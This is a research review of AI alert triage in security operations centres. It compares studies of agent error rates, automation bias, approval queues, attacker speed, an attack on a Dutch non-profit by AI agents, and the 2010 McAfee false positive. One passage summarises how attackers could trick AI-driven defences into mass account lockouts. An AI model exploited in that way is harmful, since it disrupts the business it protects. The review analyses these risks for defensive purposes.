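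Training alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and the warnings in Serafini's experiment also failed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, however, the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower for participants from the US military academy at West Point than for the general public. Their training may have helped, but the academy also selects its students carefully. Having analysts practise on the tool's actual mistakes seems more promising than a general warning not to trust it, but this has yet to be tested in a SOC.

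A simpler change would be to make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens could easily have this flaw, for example if approving a lockout takes one click but rejecting it requires a written reason. Requiring a reason for both, or for neither, would remove the difference.

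### A trial that would settle the dispute

A SOC could add AI verdicts to the trial with planted alerts described in the previous section. It would randomly assign each case to one of three conditions: the analyst sees the verdict immediately, sees it only after making a decision, or never sees it. The planted mistakes should include false all-clears, unwarranted lockout proposals, and summaries that omit an important log entry. All three groups should see cases in the same order, so that differences in order can't explain the result.

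Such a trial would be manageable in size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 planted mistakes of each kind in each condition. They should also have independent investigators re-examine a random sample of the AI's ordinary verdicts. Researchers choose which cases get planted mistakes, but the AI's own mistakes probably occur more often in cases that would also fool a person, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

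The researchers should publish how often analysts catch wrong verdicts and how often they overturn correct ones, separately for closures and lockouts. Each organisation could then weigh these errors by the harm they would do it. If analysts caught most wrong lockouts and rejected very few correct ones, people who want approval before containment would have the evidence they now lack. If analysts caught few wrong lockouts and rejected many correct ones, the Rotterdam firm would be safer letting the software lock the clerk's account and having the night analyst check the alerts the software had closed.

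## How accurate AI triage is, alone and with an analyst

How much a human reviewer can add depends on how often the AI is wrong, and error rates varied widely in tests published in 2026. In one test, an AI agent missed 3% of attack alerts, while five others built on the same model missed between 40% and 70%. Analysts with an AI assistant usually finish sooner, and in a trial with 148 participants they also reached the right conclusion more often. But that trial used only two alerts, and hardly any research has tested whether an analyst and an AI system together do better than the AI system alone.

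### What a fair test needs

A useless triage tool can have the same accuracy as an excellent one. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts and 100 of them are real attacks. A tool that closes every alert misses every attack but is still 99% accurate, because it is right about the 9,900 harmless alerts. A tool that catches all 100 attacks but also escalates 100 harmless alerts is 99% accurate too, so a vendor could advertise both with the same figure.

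A fair test counts missed attacks separately from false alarms. It also uses a realistic share of attacks, or at least gives both error rates so readers can work out how the tool would perform at their own SOC.

The accuracy of AI triage is hard to measure because nobody in a working SOC knows for certain which closed alerts were real attacks. Researchers can treat the analysts' verdicts as correct, but this measures the AI's agreement with analysts rather than its accuracy. They can also stage attacks and record everything, so they know exactly which alerts the attacks caused. But staged attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones, and simulated employees rarely behave as oddly as real employees. Most available studies have either alerts from a working SOC or a reliable record of which alerts came from attacks, but not both.

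A test should also name the AI model, because a result for last year's model may not hold for this year's.

### Agents tested on their own

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the logs of a recorded four-day attack scenario. Each agent received one alert at a time and could search a live SIEM for evidence before closing or escalating the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. All the agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

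The simplest agent, which ran up to three searches before answering, missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or about 40%. Its overall accuracy still works out at about 93%, because it wrongly escalated only one harmless alert. More elaborate agents did no better. One that reviewed its own conclusions corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

Many of the mistakes followed a search that found nothing. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. If an agent looked for the Rotterdam clerk's forwarding rule in the wrong log and found nothing, it could easily take that as evidence that the clerk was on holiday.

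Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to avoid these mistakes. One agent investigates the alert and reaches a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

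The researchers also ran AIDA with other models on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The last column below is calculated from the precision and detection rates they report.

| Agent and model | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest agent, GPT-4.1 (all 1,247 alerts) | 40% | 0.1% |
| AIDA, GPT-4.1 (all 1,247 alerts) | 3% | 1% |
| AIDA, Qwen3.5 9B | 7% | 0.4% |
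| AIDA, Gemma4 31B | 0% | 13% |
| AIDA, Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 12% |
| AIDA, GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 2% |
| AIDA, Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 17% |

The same agent design can therefore be excellent or useless depending on the model, and a bigger model isn't always better. A SOC that changes its agent's model should test the agent again.

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this benchmark. If AIDA kept the same error rates at a SOC where 1% of 10,000 alerts were attacks, it would catch 97 of the 100 attacks and escalate about 116 harmless alerts. Fewer than half of its escalations would be attacks, compared with 95% in the benchmark. A larger share of its closures would be correct, with only about 3 attacks among nearly 9,800 closed alerts.

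Those error rates may not hold for other attacks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have made fewer errors of both kinds than AIDA, without any AI, by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest. AIDA also missed four of the five alerts about other stages of the attack, though five is too few to judge by. It did well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms.

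*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. The study mainly used Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 language models. A language model used as a filter removed 90% of the false positives that reached it, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks. Further trial-and-error training made a small model, Qwen3-4B, close more alerts about unfamiliar attacks.

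Gemini 4 did much better when a fixed policy limited what it could close. The policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident. In three simulations, 80% of the detected attacks went to analysts regardless of the model's assessment, and the model closed none of the 25 that the policy left it to decide. In three new simulations, it wrongly closed four attacks. The first result was encouraging but far from conclusive, because a model that wrongly closed one attack in ten would still make no mistakes on 25 about 7% of the time.

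Even with this policy, the whole system caught only 61% of attacks in the first three simulations and 57% in the next three. Most of the missed attacks never reached the model. The system caught 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had left out while tuning it. For a SOC with similar gaps, better detection rules would probably prevent more harm than a better triage agent.

Newer models seem to be improving. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and on 229 questions about what had happened in 25 incidents. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet clearly outperformed earlier models, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. The incidents came from public training exercises, so the researchers reworded them and renamed the files to stop models from recalling published answers. They also tested models on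 exercises published after the models' training ended.

Tsegai and colleagues point out that the alert tasks in that benchmark come with the relevant network recording. The model doesn't have to work out where to look, which the GPT-4.1 agents often failed to do. Blackard (2026) makes a similar distinction in *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS Institute paper on agents for forensic triage. Many AI tools can summarise an alert, but an investigation usually requires more than a static summary, and Blackard is still uncertain how useful language models are for this work.

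*SIR-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, puts the share of real attacks that Tier 2 analysts detect at about 85–90%, and the share of false alarms they reject at 70–80%. AIDA's rates are higher on both counts, but the analysts weren't judging AIDA's alerts. An analyst would probably also do well on a set in which two rules account for nearly all the attacks.

### An assistant on real tickets

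Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou reported a small test on real alerts in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, presented at a February 2026 workshop on SOC operations, part of the NDSS security conference. Two of them had worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, where they built an assistant on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that ran on the SOC's own machines. The assistant searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report.

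The two researchers split eight tickets between them and handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. They were faster with the assistant on seven of the eight. The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, but that matches its figures only without the ticket that took longer with the assistant. Across all eight, total time fell by 36%.

The order made a large difference, because the second attempt at a ticket is easier than the first:

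| Order | Average by hand | Average with the assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Assistant first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |

Comparing only first attempts removes this effect. These averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the assistant, a saving of 37%, though the two groups had different tickets. The assistant therefore seems likely to save some time, but four tickets per group are too few to measure how much.

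The paper doesn't measure accuracy, but it describes one serious mistake. An alert warned of a possible attack on a web server's database through a command called REVERSE. The assistant relied on the alert and the sender's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to inspect the actual traffic, the assistant found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in the file name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. A system with permission to act on its first verdict could have taken a working web server offline.

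Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own tool, which probably favoured it. The work was funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, not a vendor.

A follow-up with the same funders, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, covers 108 tickets that six of the SOC's regular analysts chose to run through a later version of the assistant, mostly using the GLM-4.7-Flash model. The analysts reached the same verdict as the assistant on 67% of the tickets, but reused its text much more often. The three who used it most had median closing times of about 8, 10 and 21 minutes. The paper estimates a time saving of 30–50% from these times and the analysts' own estimates, but nobody timed comparable tickets without the assistant.

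In most of the disagreements, the assistant was more cautious than the analyst. It classified 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of private network tunnel, which is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The assistant treated it as suspicious because it lacked this context. In seven other cases, the assistant classified as malicious an alert that the analyst judged harmless. The paper describes one of these as a clear error by the assistant and the rest as judgement calls.

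The paper's figures also imply that analysts agreed with the assistant on all 38 alerts it classified as harmless. All 38 may have been harmless, but any attack the assistant missed would be among them. The analysts read the assistant's report before deciding, so their agreement can't rule out automation bias. The researchers suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets, which would be a much better test.

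*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for assistants to learn facts like the one about student tunnels. The workshop paper's three authors also co-wrote this one. The assistant would work as an analyst's apprentice, and its developers would use the analyst's corrections to retrain it, change its instructions or add to the information it can look up. The paper is mainly a proposal, with a case study at a real SOC that its authors call preliminary. Their claim that the approach would have greatly helped defenders against the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails is speculative, since they didn't test it on the evidence from either attack.

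### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also compares analysts with and without AI, but with far more participants. The alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, tested a product from Dropzone AI in July and August 2025. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work or incident response to two groups. According to Dropzone AI, one group used its investigation platform and the other used two standard tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel.

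All participants investigated the same two simulated alerts, the first about access to cloud storage and the second about failed logins. Both alerts had already passed a first review, so the trial tested Tier 2 work. The results below come from the alliance's article *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025).

| | With Dropzone AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Right conclusion, login alert | 85% | 63% |
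| Speed compared with working by hand | 45% and 61% faster | – |
| Change in completeness from first alert to second | Down 16% | Down 29% |
| Change in length of written steps | Up 7% | Down 27% |
| Change in length of conclusions | Down 14% | Down 20% |

Published accounts of the accuracy results conflict. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group 86% and 81%, which would cut the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance is unlikely to explain gains of 22 to 29 points, but it could easily explain a gain of 4. The alliance's own percentages fit its headline claim of "22-29% more accurate", if that means percentage points, but its press release assigns the 22% to the first alert and the 29% to the second, the reverse of the table.

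Even if the larger figures are right, they describe only two alerts. More participants would improve the estimate of how much Dropzone AI helps with those two, but would not show how much it helps with the thousands of others a SOC sees. The report also says the trial concerned cases where "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both alerts called for action, an analyst who escalated everything would have scored 100%, and the trial did not test how analysts handle false alarms.

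The alliance attributes the fall in completeness to fatigue, and says AI halved the fall. To score completeness, it checked each answer for seven steps that experts considered necessary. But participants did two different investigations, so completeness may have fallen because some steps were less obvious for the second alert. Doing two investigations is also very different from working a night shift. Longer notes are also weak evidence of careful work, especially if an AI system has supplied text that the analyst can copy.

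Virtualization Review reports that both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. It takes this as a sign that the AI didn't cause overreliance, but the confidence scores don't show that. The manual group was very confident even though, by the alliance's figures, about a third of its conclusions were wrong. To detect overreliance, the trial would have had to include cases in which Dropzone AI was wrong.

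Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the alliance and supports the project. The alliance says the company has no influence over the content of its research. Dropzone AI calls the study independent, but that is generous because the company supported the study and the study tested its product.

An earlier trial, Microsoft's 2023 test of its GPT-4-based Security Copilot, found a smaller gain in accuracy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that the 149 novices in the trial were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the tool. The review notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product, that the trial wasn't blinded and that nobody has independently replicated it. Some academic tests avoid the commercial interest but use less realistic participants. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used simulated analysts and non-expert volunteers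 to test an assistant that suggests useful context for an alert.

### AI, analyst and both on the same alerts

To find out whether an analyst and an AI do better together than either does alone, researchers need results for the AI, the analyst and the pair on the same cases. None of the studies above has all three.

| Study | AI alone | Analyst alone | Both together | Independent answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
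| Tsegai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, from recorded attacks |
| Canale | Yes | No | No | Yes, from simulated attacks |
| Banstola and colleagues | Not scored | Time only | Time only | No |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | Draft verdicts | No | Yes | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from experts |

In Bono's phishing trial at Microsoft, the AI agent was right about 95% of the emails it marked as harmless. Analysts who saw its verdicts were right about roughly 84% of those emails, and analysts who worked alone about roughly 66%. On the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly marked as harmless, analysts who worked alone did best, followed by those who saw its verdicts.

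On both measures, analysts working with the agent scored between the agent alone and unaided analysts. Adding the agent made analysts more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes. Because Bono set the error rate by planting the mistakes, the trial doesn't show which of the three arrangements would work best in a SOC, where the agent's errors would occur naturally.

The trial proposed in the previous section could settle this if the software also recorded its classification of every alert before any analyst saw it. This would provide the AI-alone results at almost no extra cost. The random sample that independent investigators re-examine should include alerts that both the software and the analysts closed.

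That sample would have to be large. In the earlier laptop example, closing alerts without review was worthwhile only if fewer than one in 2,000 were real attacks. To be 95% confident that an agent met this standard, investigators would need to re-examine about 6,000 of its closed alerts and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. A single SOC may not have enough staff time for this, but a large provider that monitors hundreds of customers could do it, and so could a group of SOCs that shared the work.

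Researchers would also need to update the results when the model changed. They could replay the recorded alerts through each new model without involving analysts, as long as they kept the answers secret so that no vendor could train on them. They would have to repeat the tests with analysts less often, mainly when the new model made different kinds of mistakes or explained its mistakes more persuasively.

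## What waiting for a person costs, and what mistaken responses cost

A SOC that knew the exact error rates of its software and its analysts would still have to decide whether a human check was worth the wait. An intruder can use the minutes or hours before an analyst answers, while a mistaken automatic response can stop people from working. The available records measure both harms badly. Attack statistics show how fast intruders move, but not how much damage they do while a response awaits approval, and mistaken responses mostly come to light when they are big enough to make the news. An analyst may need only a few minutes to decide, and the rest of the delay is time spent waiting for someone to reach the desk or clear the queue.

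### Staffing one desk day and night

A SOC has to employ about five people to keep one analyst at the desk around the clock. Filling the post takes 8,736 hours a year, and a person on a 40-hour contract works about 1,760 if they lose eight weeks to leave, illness and training. Without those absences, 4.2 people would be enough.

If the Rotterdam firm already has an analyst during office hours, it needs nearly four more to cover nights and weekends. In the earlier example, an intruder left in the clerk's account overnight cost the firm €10,000. If four analysts cost €280,000 a year, they would have to stop about 28 such intrusions a year to cover their cost. If software locked accounts at night instead and made 20 mistakes a year at €400 each, the total would be €8,000. A night analyst does more than approve lockouts, and some mistaken responses cost far more than €400, but a small firm would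 struggle to justify a night shift just to approve lockouts.

It could hire a SOC and share the cost with other customers. If five analysts cost €350,000 a year and watch 50 customers, each customer pays €7,000, though the analysts are less likely to know that the clerk is at a wedding in São Paulo. Or it could keep someone on call, which is cheaper still but adds the time that person takes to wake up and log in. SANS asks organisations whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, says that advanced AI leaves less time to intervene in attacks and that small and medium-sized businesses are especially vulnerable; these businesses are also the least able to pay for five analysts.

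Having people review every alert takes much more analyst time. At 12 minutes each, 1,000 alerts take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. If that many arrive every day, the SOC needs more than 40 analysts. At the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs gives for large organisations, it would need about 125. Survey estimates of alert volume vary widely, but even at the lower averages, most teams could not review every alert.

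Analysts have much less work if they approve only containment. If software investigates all 1,000 alerts and asks permission for 20 lockouts, reviewing those requests at 12 minutes each takes four hours a day. The SOC still needs five people because it can't predict when the requests will come. It is mostly paying analysts to be available, so they may as well spend the quiet hours checking alerts that the software has closed.

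### How a queue turns minutes into hours

Even with someone at the desk, requests can wait a long time. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one analyst:

mean time from arrival to decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose the analyst takes an average of ten minutes to clear an alert, or six alerts an hour. If 4.8 alerts arrive per hour, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1 / (6 − 4.8) hours, or 50 minutes, including 40 minutes of waiting. If 5.7 arrive per hour, the mean is 1 / (6 − 5.7) hours, or 200 minutes. The delay quadruples when the workload increases by less than a fifth, because an analyst who is busy 95% of the time has almost no chance to catch up after a busy spell.

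The formula describes an M/M/1 queue. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are very long), and that one analyst handles alerts in order without breaks. It gives a long-run average, which exists only if alerts arrive more slowly than the analyst can clear them.

None of these assumptions holds in a real SOC. One attack can raise a dozen alerts at once, so waits are longest when they matter most. But if every alert took exactly ten minutes, the 50-minute mean would fall to 30 minutes. The result is also very sensitive to handling time. If alerts took 12 minutes, as in the staffing calculation, 4.8 arrivals an hour would produce a mean of five hours, and at 5.7 arrivals an hour the queue would grow throughout the shift.

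The same theory gives a rough idea of what would shorten the wait.

| Arrangement | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| One analyst, 4.8 alerts an hour | 50 minutes |
| One analyst, 5.7 alerts an hour | 200 minutes |
| Two analysts, 4.8 alerts an hour | 12 minutes |
| Two analysts sharing 9.6 alerts an hour | 28 minutes |
| One analyst who needs two minutes per alert, 5.7 an hour | 2.5 minutes |
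| One analyst who drops everything for urgent alerts, one every five hours | 10 minutes for the urgent ones |

Two analysts who share a queue respond to alerts faster than two with separate queues, even when each person's workload is the same. This favours large outsourced SOCs. The change in the last row of the table is the cheapest improvement, but it works only if the software rates the alert correctly.

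The two-minute row depends on software gathering the information. Slankamenac told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour on this before making a judgement. An agent that did it instead could remove most of the delay and leave the decision with a person. He also warned that an organisation can automate an entire investigation and then leave the response waiting for one approver. The analyst with 200 lockouts to approve also had about two minutes for each, which was barely enough time to read the logs.

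### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the usual measure of how long defenders have to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Its average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the average was 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018, when CrowdStrike introduced the measure.

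ReliaQuest, another security company, found that breakout time in its customers' incidents averaged 34 minutes in 2025, with a fastest time of four minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) adds that the fastest data theft took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours in 2024. Columbus also quotes Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which says attackers in its fastest cases went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. That is 12 times as long as ReliaQuest's fastest theft, so Unit 42 probably means a group of fast cases and not the single fastest.

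The last column assumes that an approval takes ten minutes from request to answer, and shows how soon the SOC would have to detect the intruder to contain them in time.

| Measurement | Time | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest spread, CrowdStrike | 27 seconds | None |
| Fastest spread, ReliaQuest | 4 minutes | None |
| Fastest data theft, ReliaQuest | 6 minutes | None |
| Average spread, CrowdStrike | 29 minutes | 19 minutes |
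| Average spread, ReliaQuest | 34 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Data theft in fast cases, Unit 42 | 72 minutes | 62 minutes |

A ten-minute approval would have been too late in the three fastest cases, but automatic containment might not have been in time either. Software that waits for several signals before it acts, as Microsoft's attack disruption does, might easily need more than the 27 seconds the fastest intruder took. It would have had a better chance against the intruders who took four and six minutes. Waiting for approval adds only the harm done between the moment the software could have acted and the moment a person answers.

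How often an ordinary intrusion spreads in that gap depends on how the times are distributed, not just on their average. As a rough guide, suppose they are exponentially distributed with a mean of 29 minutes. If the software could act five minutes after the first access, waiting ten minutes for approval would allow about 25% of all intruders to spread when they could have been contained. A 50-minute wait would raise that share to 69%. If the software needed 19 minutes to detect the intruder, the share for a ten-minute wait would be only about 15%, because nearly half of the intruders would already have spread. A given approval delay therefore allows more avoidable spread when detection is faster.

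These figures have a few limits:

- Breakout time covers only intruders who moved to a second system, so it leaves out those who never did.
- Spreading isn't the same as causing damage. A SOC that contains an intruder on the second machine has more to clean up but may have lost nothing important.
- The intruder in the clerk's mailbox has no need to reach another machine, so the relevant time is how long it takes to copy the mail.
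- The companies that publish the figures sell faster responses.

Many intrusions also last far longer than any approval. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that intruders in 2025 were present for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities. Waiting ten minutes for approval after 14 days adds about 0.05% to the intruder's time. In these cases, finding the intruder sooner matters much more than whether the response waits for a person, although an intruder who has had two weeks to prepare may be able to do a lot of damage in those ten minutes.

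Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, often one that deploys ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of investigations. The first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so a 22-second hand-off doesn't necessarily mean that the second group has started using the access. In one case, the second group became active at the keyboard about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. An analyst who responded within an hour might have prevented this by isolating a single computer, but one with a 200-minute queue would probably have been too late.

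Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion. That is sensible, but if an analyst treats every alert as urgent, the alerts will queue as they did before. Letting software isolate the one infected computer would follow the advice without using any of the analyst's time.

AI agents may make each minute of delay more harmful. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At those rates, during a ten-minute wait for approval, an agent could issue about 250 commands and a person perhaps ten. Meyers adds that the agents use known techniques, only faster. CrowdStrike now wants to replace breakout time as a measure. Its old target was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60, which Meyers now considers "kind of dead".

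Others are less alarmed. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) finds that AI hasn't transformed practical defence. That may have changed since. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters had recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, though some of the increase could come from looking harder. Comparisons with earlier years will also be difficult. CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, but this year's edition added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

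### Twenty-eight hours at a Dutch non-profit

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer researchers look for software flaws and warn the organisations affected, has published a timeline of an attack by AI agents on its systems. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the helpdesk software that DIVD runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that they gained full control of the system in seconds, then reached other services and copied data. DIVD said it could see an agent choosing each step by itself, quickly but sloppily. At one point the agent spoiled its own attempt to intercept traffic by trying many passwords at the same time.

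According to Columbus, DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. The team took 19 hours to mount a first response, during which it drew up a containment plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. The volunteers had to assemble in person.

A ten-minute approval step would have added about 0.6% to those 28 hours. DIVD lost time because nobody was ready to respond. Software that cut the Zammad server off from the network as soon as it detected the attack could have removed almost the whole delay, but an analyst on duty with authority to do the same could have removed nearly as much. The case is therefore good evidence for automatic containment in organisations with nobody on call, but only weak evidence against requiring approval in a SOC that is staffed at night.

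Neither arrangement would have saved the first server, which the attackers controlled within seconds. It is also unclear how much a faster response would have saved elsewhere, because DIVD hadn't disclosed what data the agents reached or how much they took in the first 19 minutes. It credited its network segmentation, which limits how far an intruder can move between systems, and its staff's actions after detection. The attack was also noisy. A quieter one might have gone unnoticed for days, and then it would hardly have mattered whether the response was automatic or waited for a click. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, lists the case as open, so its account may change.

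Segmentation limits the harm caused by delay without anyone having to judge whether an alert is real. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* makes a similar case for systems that refuse unauthorised access to data before investigators have identified a threat. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that many attacks by AI agents still succeed through basic security gaps. An organisation that closed those gaps could more safely wait longer for a person.

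ReliaQuest says its customers contain threats in an average of four minutes with AI agents, compared with 16 hours for manual response without automation. This difference doesn't show how much time approval adds, because manual response also includes finding the alert, gathering evidence and carrying out the containment by hand. ReliaQuest's customers may also use agents mainly for the clearest cases. Neither average covers the arrangement that most supporters of approval want, in which software does everything except the final approval, which an analyst gives. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (2026) describes a consultancy's claim that waiting for manual approval lets attackers spread. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the length of the wait, which could be two minutes or a weekend.

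### McAfee's update of April 2010

A mistaken response can also do great harm. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that made its software mistake svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus called Wecorl. The software quarantined the file, and the affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's US-CERT, identified the affected systems as Windows XP computers with Service Pack 3.

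The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) lists Kansas City's police department, the University of Kansas Hospital and about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals among the reported victims. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reports that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, and that police and fire departments in Lexington, Kentucky, also had problems. McAfee said the error affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. This is a share of customers, not computers, so a customer that lost three machines would count the same as one that lost thousands.

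McAfee quickly withdrew the update and released a clean one, but the broken computers couldn't download it. A repair tool came out early on Friday, two days after the error. BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains that staff had to download the tool on a working computer, save it to portable media and carry it to each affected machine. USB drives also depended on the missing file, which made this harder. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing 1,000 computers would take 250 hours, longer than reviewing 1,000 alerts.

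Quarantine is meant to be reversible, because the software moves a file to a safe place and an administrator can put it back. But McAfee's faulty DAT 5958 update quarantined a file that ran the services administrators needed to restore it remotely. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that McAfee's central management tool appears to have spread the update faster, and that administrators couldn't use the tool to undo it. A SOC that classifies an action as reversible should therefore test the reversal on a machine that has already undergone the action. The same caution applies to an agent allowed to disable accounts, since it could lock out the only administrator able to restore them.

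Approval for each file might have helped a little. An administrator who knew Windows could have recognised svchost.exe, but malware often uses the names of system files, so others would probably have trusted the warning. Testing the update on a few computers first would have been far more effective and would have needed only one person's attention. A limit on the number of quarantines could also have worked, but someone would have had to count them centrally, because the software on each computer acted on its own. According to McAfee, corporate customers who left one optional scanning feature off, as it was by default, were unaffected, so customers who had chosen stricter protection were more exposed to the company's mistake.

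In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. People often cite this outage when discussing mistaken automated responses, but it wasn't one, because the software hadn't judged any harmless activity to be malicious. The outage shows the danger of sending a change to every customer at once, not how well software can distinguish intruders from legitimate users. Requiring approval before each containment would not have prevented it.

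The McAfee error came from a fixed signature, which makes the same mistake on every machine that has the file. An AI agent that investigates each case separately may make more scattered mistakes, which are easier to repair but harder to notice. It can also repeat a mistake many times if, for example, it always misreads one kind of log. In the university test described earlier, an image's file name was enough for an assistant to recommend isolating a working web server.

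An attacker could also provoke such mistakes on purpose. Marcio Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), published in the same SANS series as Fuchs's paper, covers how someone could manipulate AI-driven responses to disrupt a business. Enriquez calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges and for limits built into the system. If an attacker could make foreign logins appear on 300 employees' accounts, an agent that locked them all would cause the disruption the attacker wanted. The firm could count these lockouts as correct, since someone really was attacking the accounts, and still lose a day's business.

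### Why the two records can't be compared directly

Breach reports give the total loss without showing how much of it was due to delay. Suppose an intruder copies 40,000 customer records in the first ten minutes and another 10,000 before an analyst approves containment after an hour. The company reports the theft of 50,000 records. If software could have acted after ten minutes, waiting for the analyst accounts for only 10,000 of them, but nobody outside the company can work that out from the total. In another breach of the same size, waiting might account for 40,000.

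Mistaken responses tend to leave no public record. When software wrongly locks the clerk's account, the clerk phones the help desk, someone restores the account, and the only trace is a closed ticket. The firm has no reason to announce the mistake. A large mistake can be reportable, since DORA's criteria for a major incident include downtime, but an ordinary lockout falls far below those thresholds. The McAfee error became public because it hit hospitals, police and a major chip maker on the same afternoon. McAfee said that false positives affect every antivirus company from time to time, which suggests that many smaller cases never made the news.

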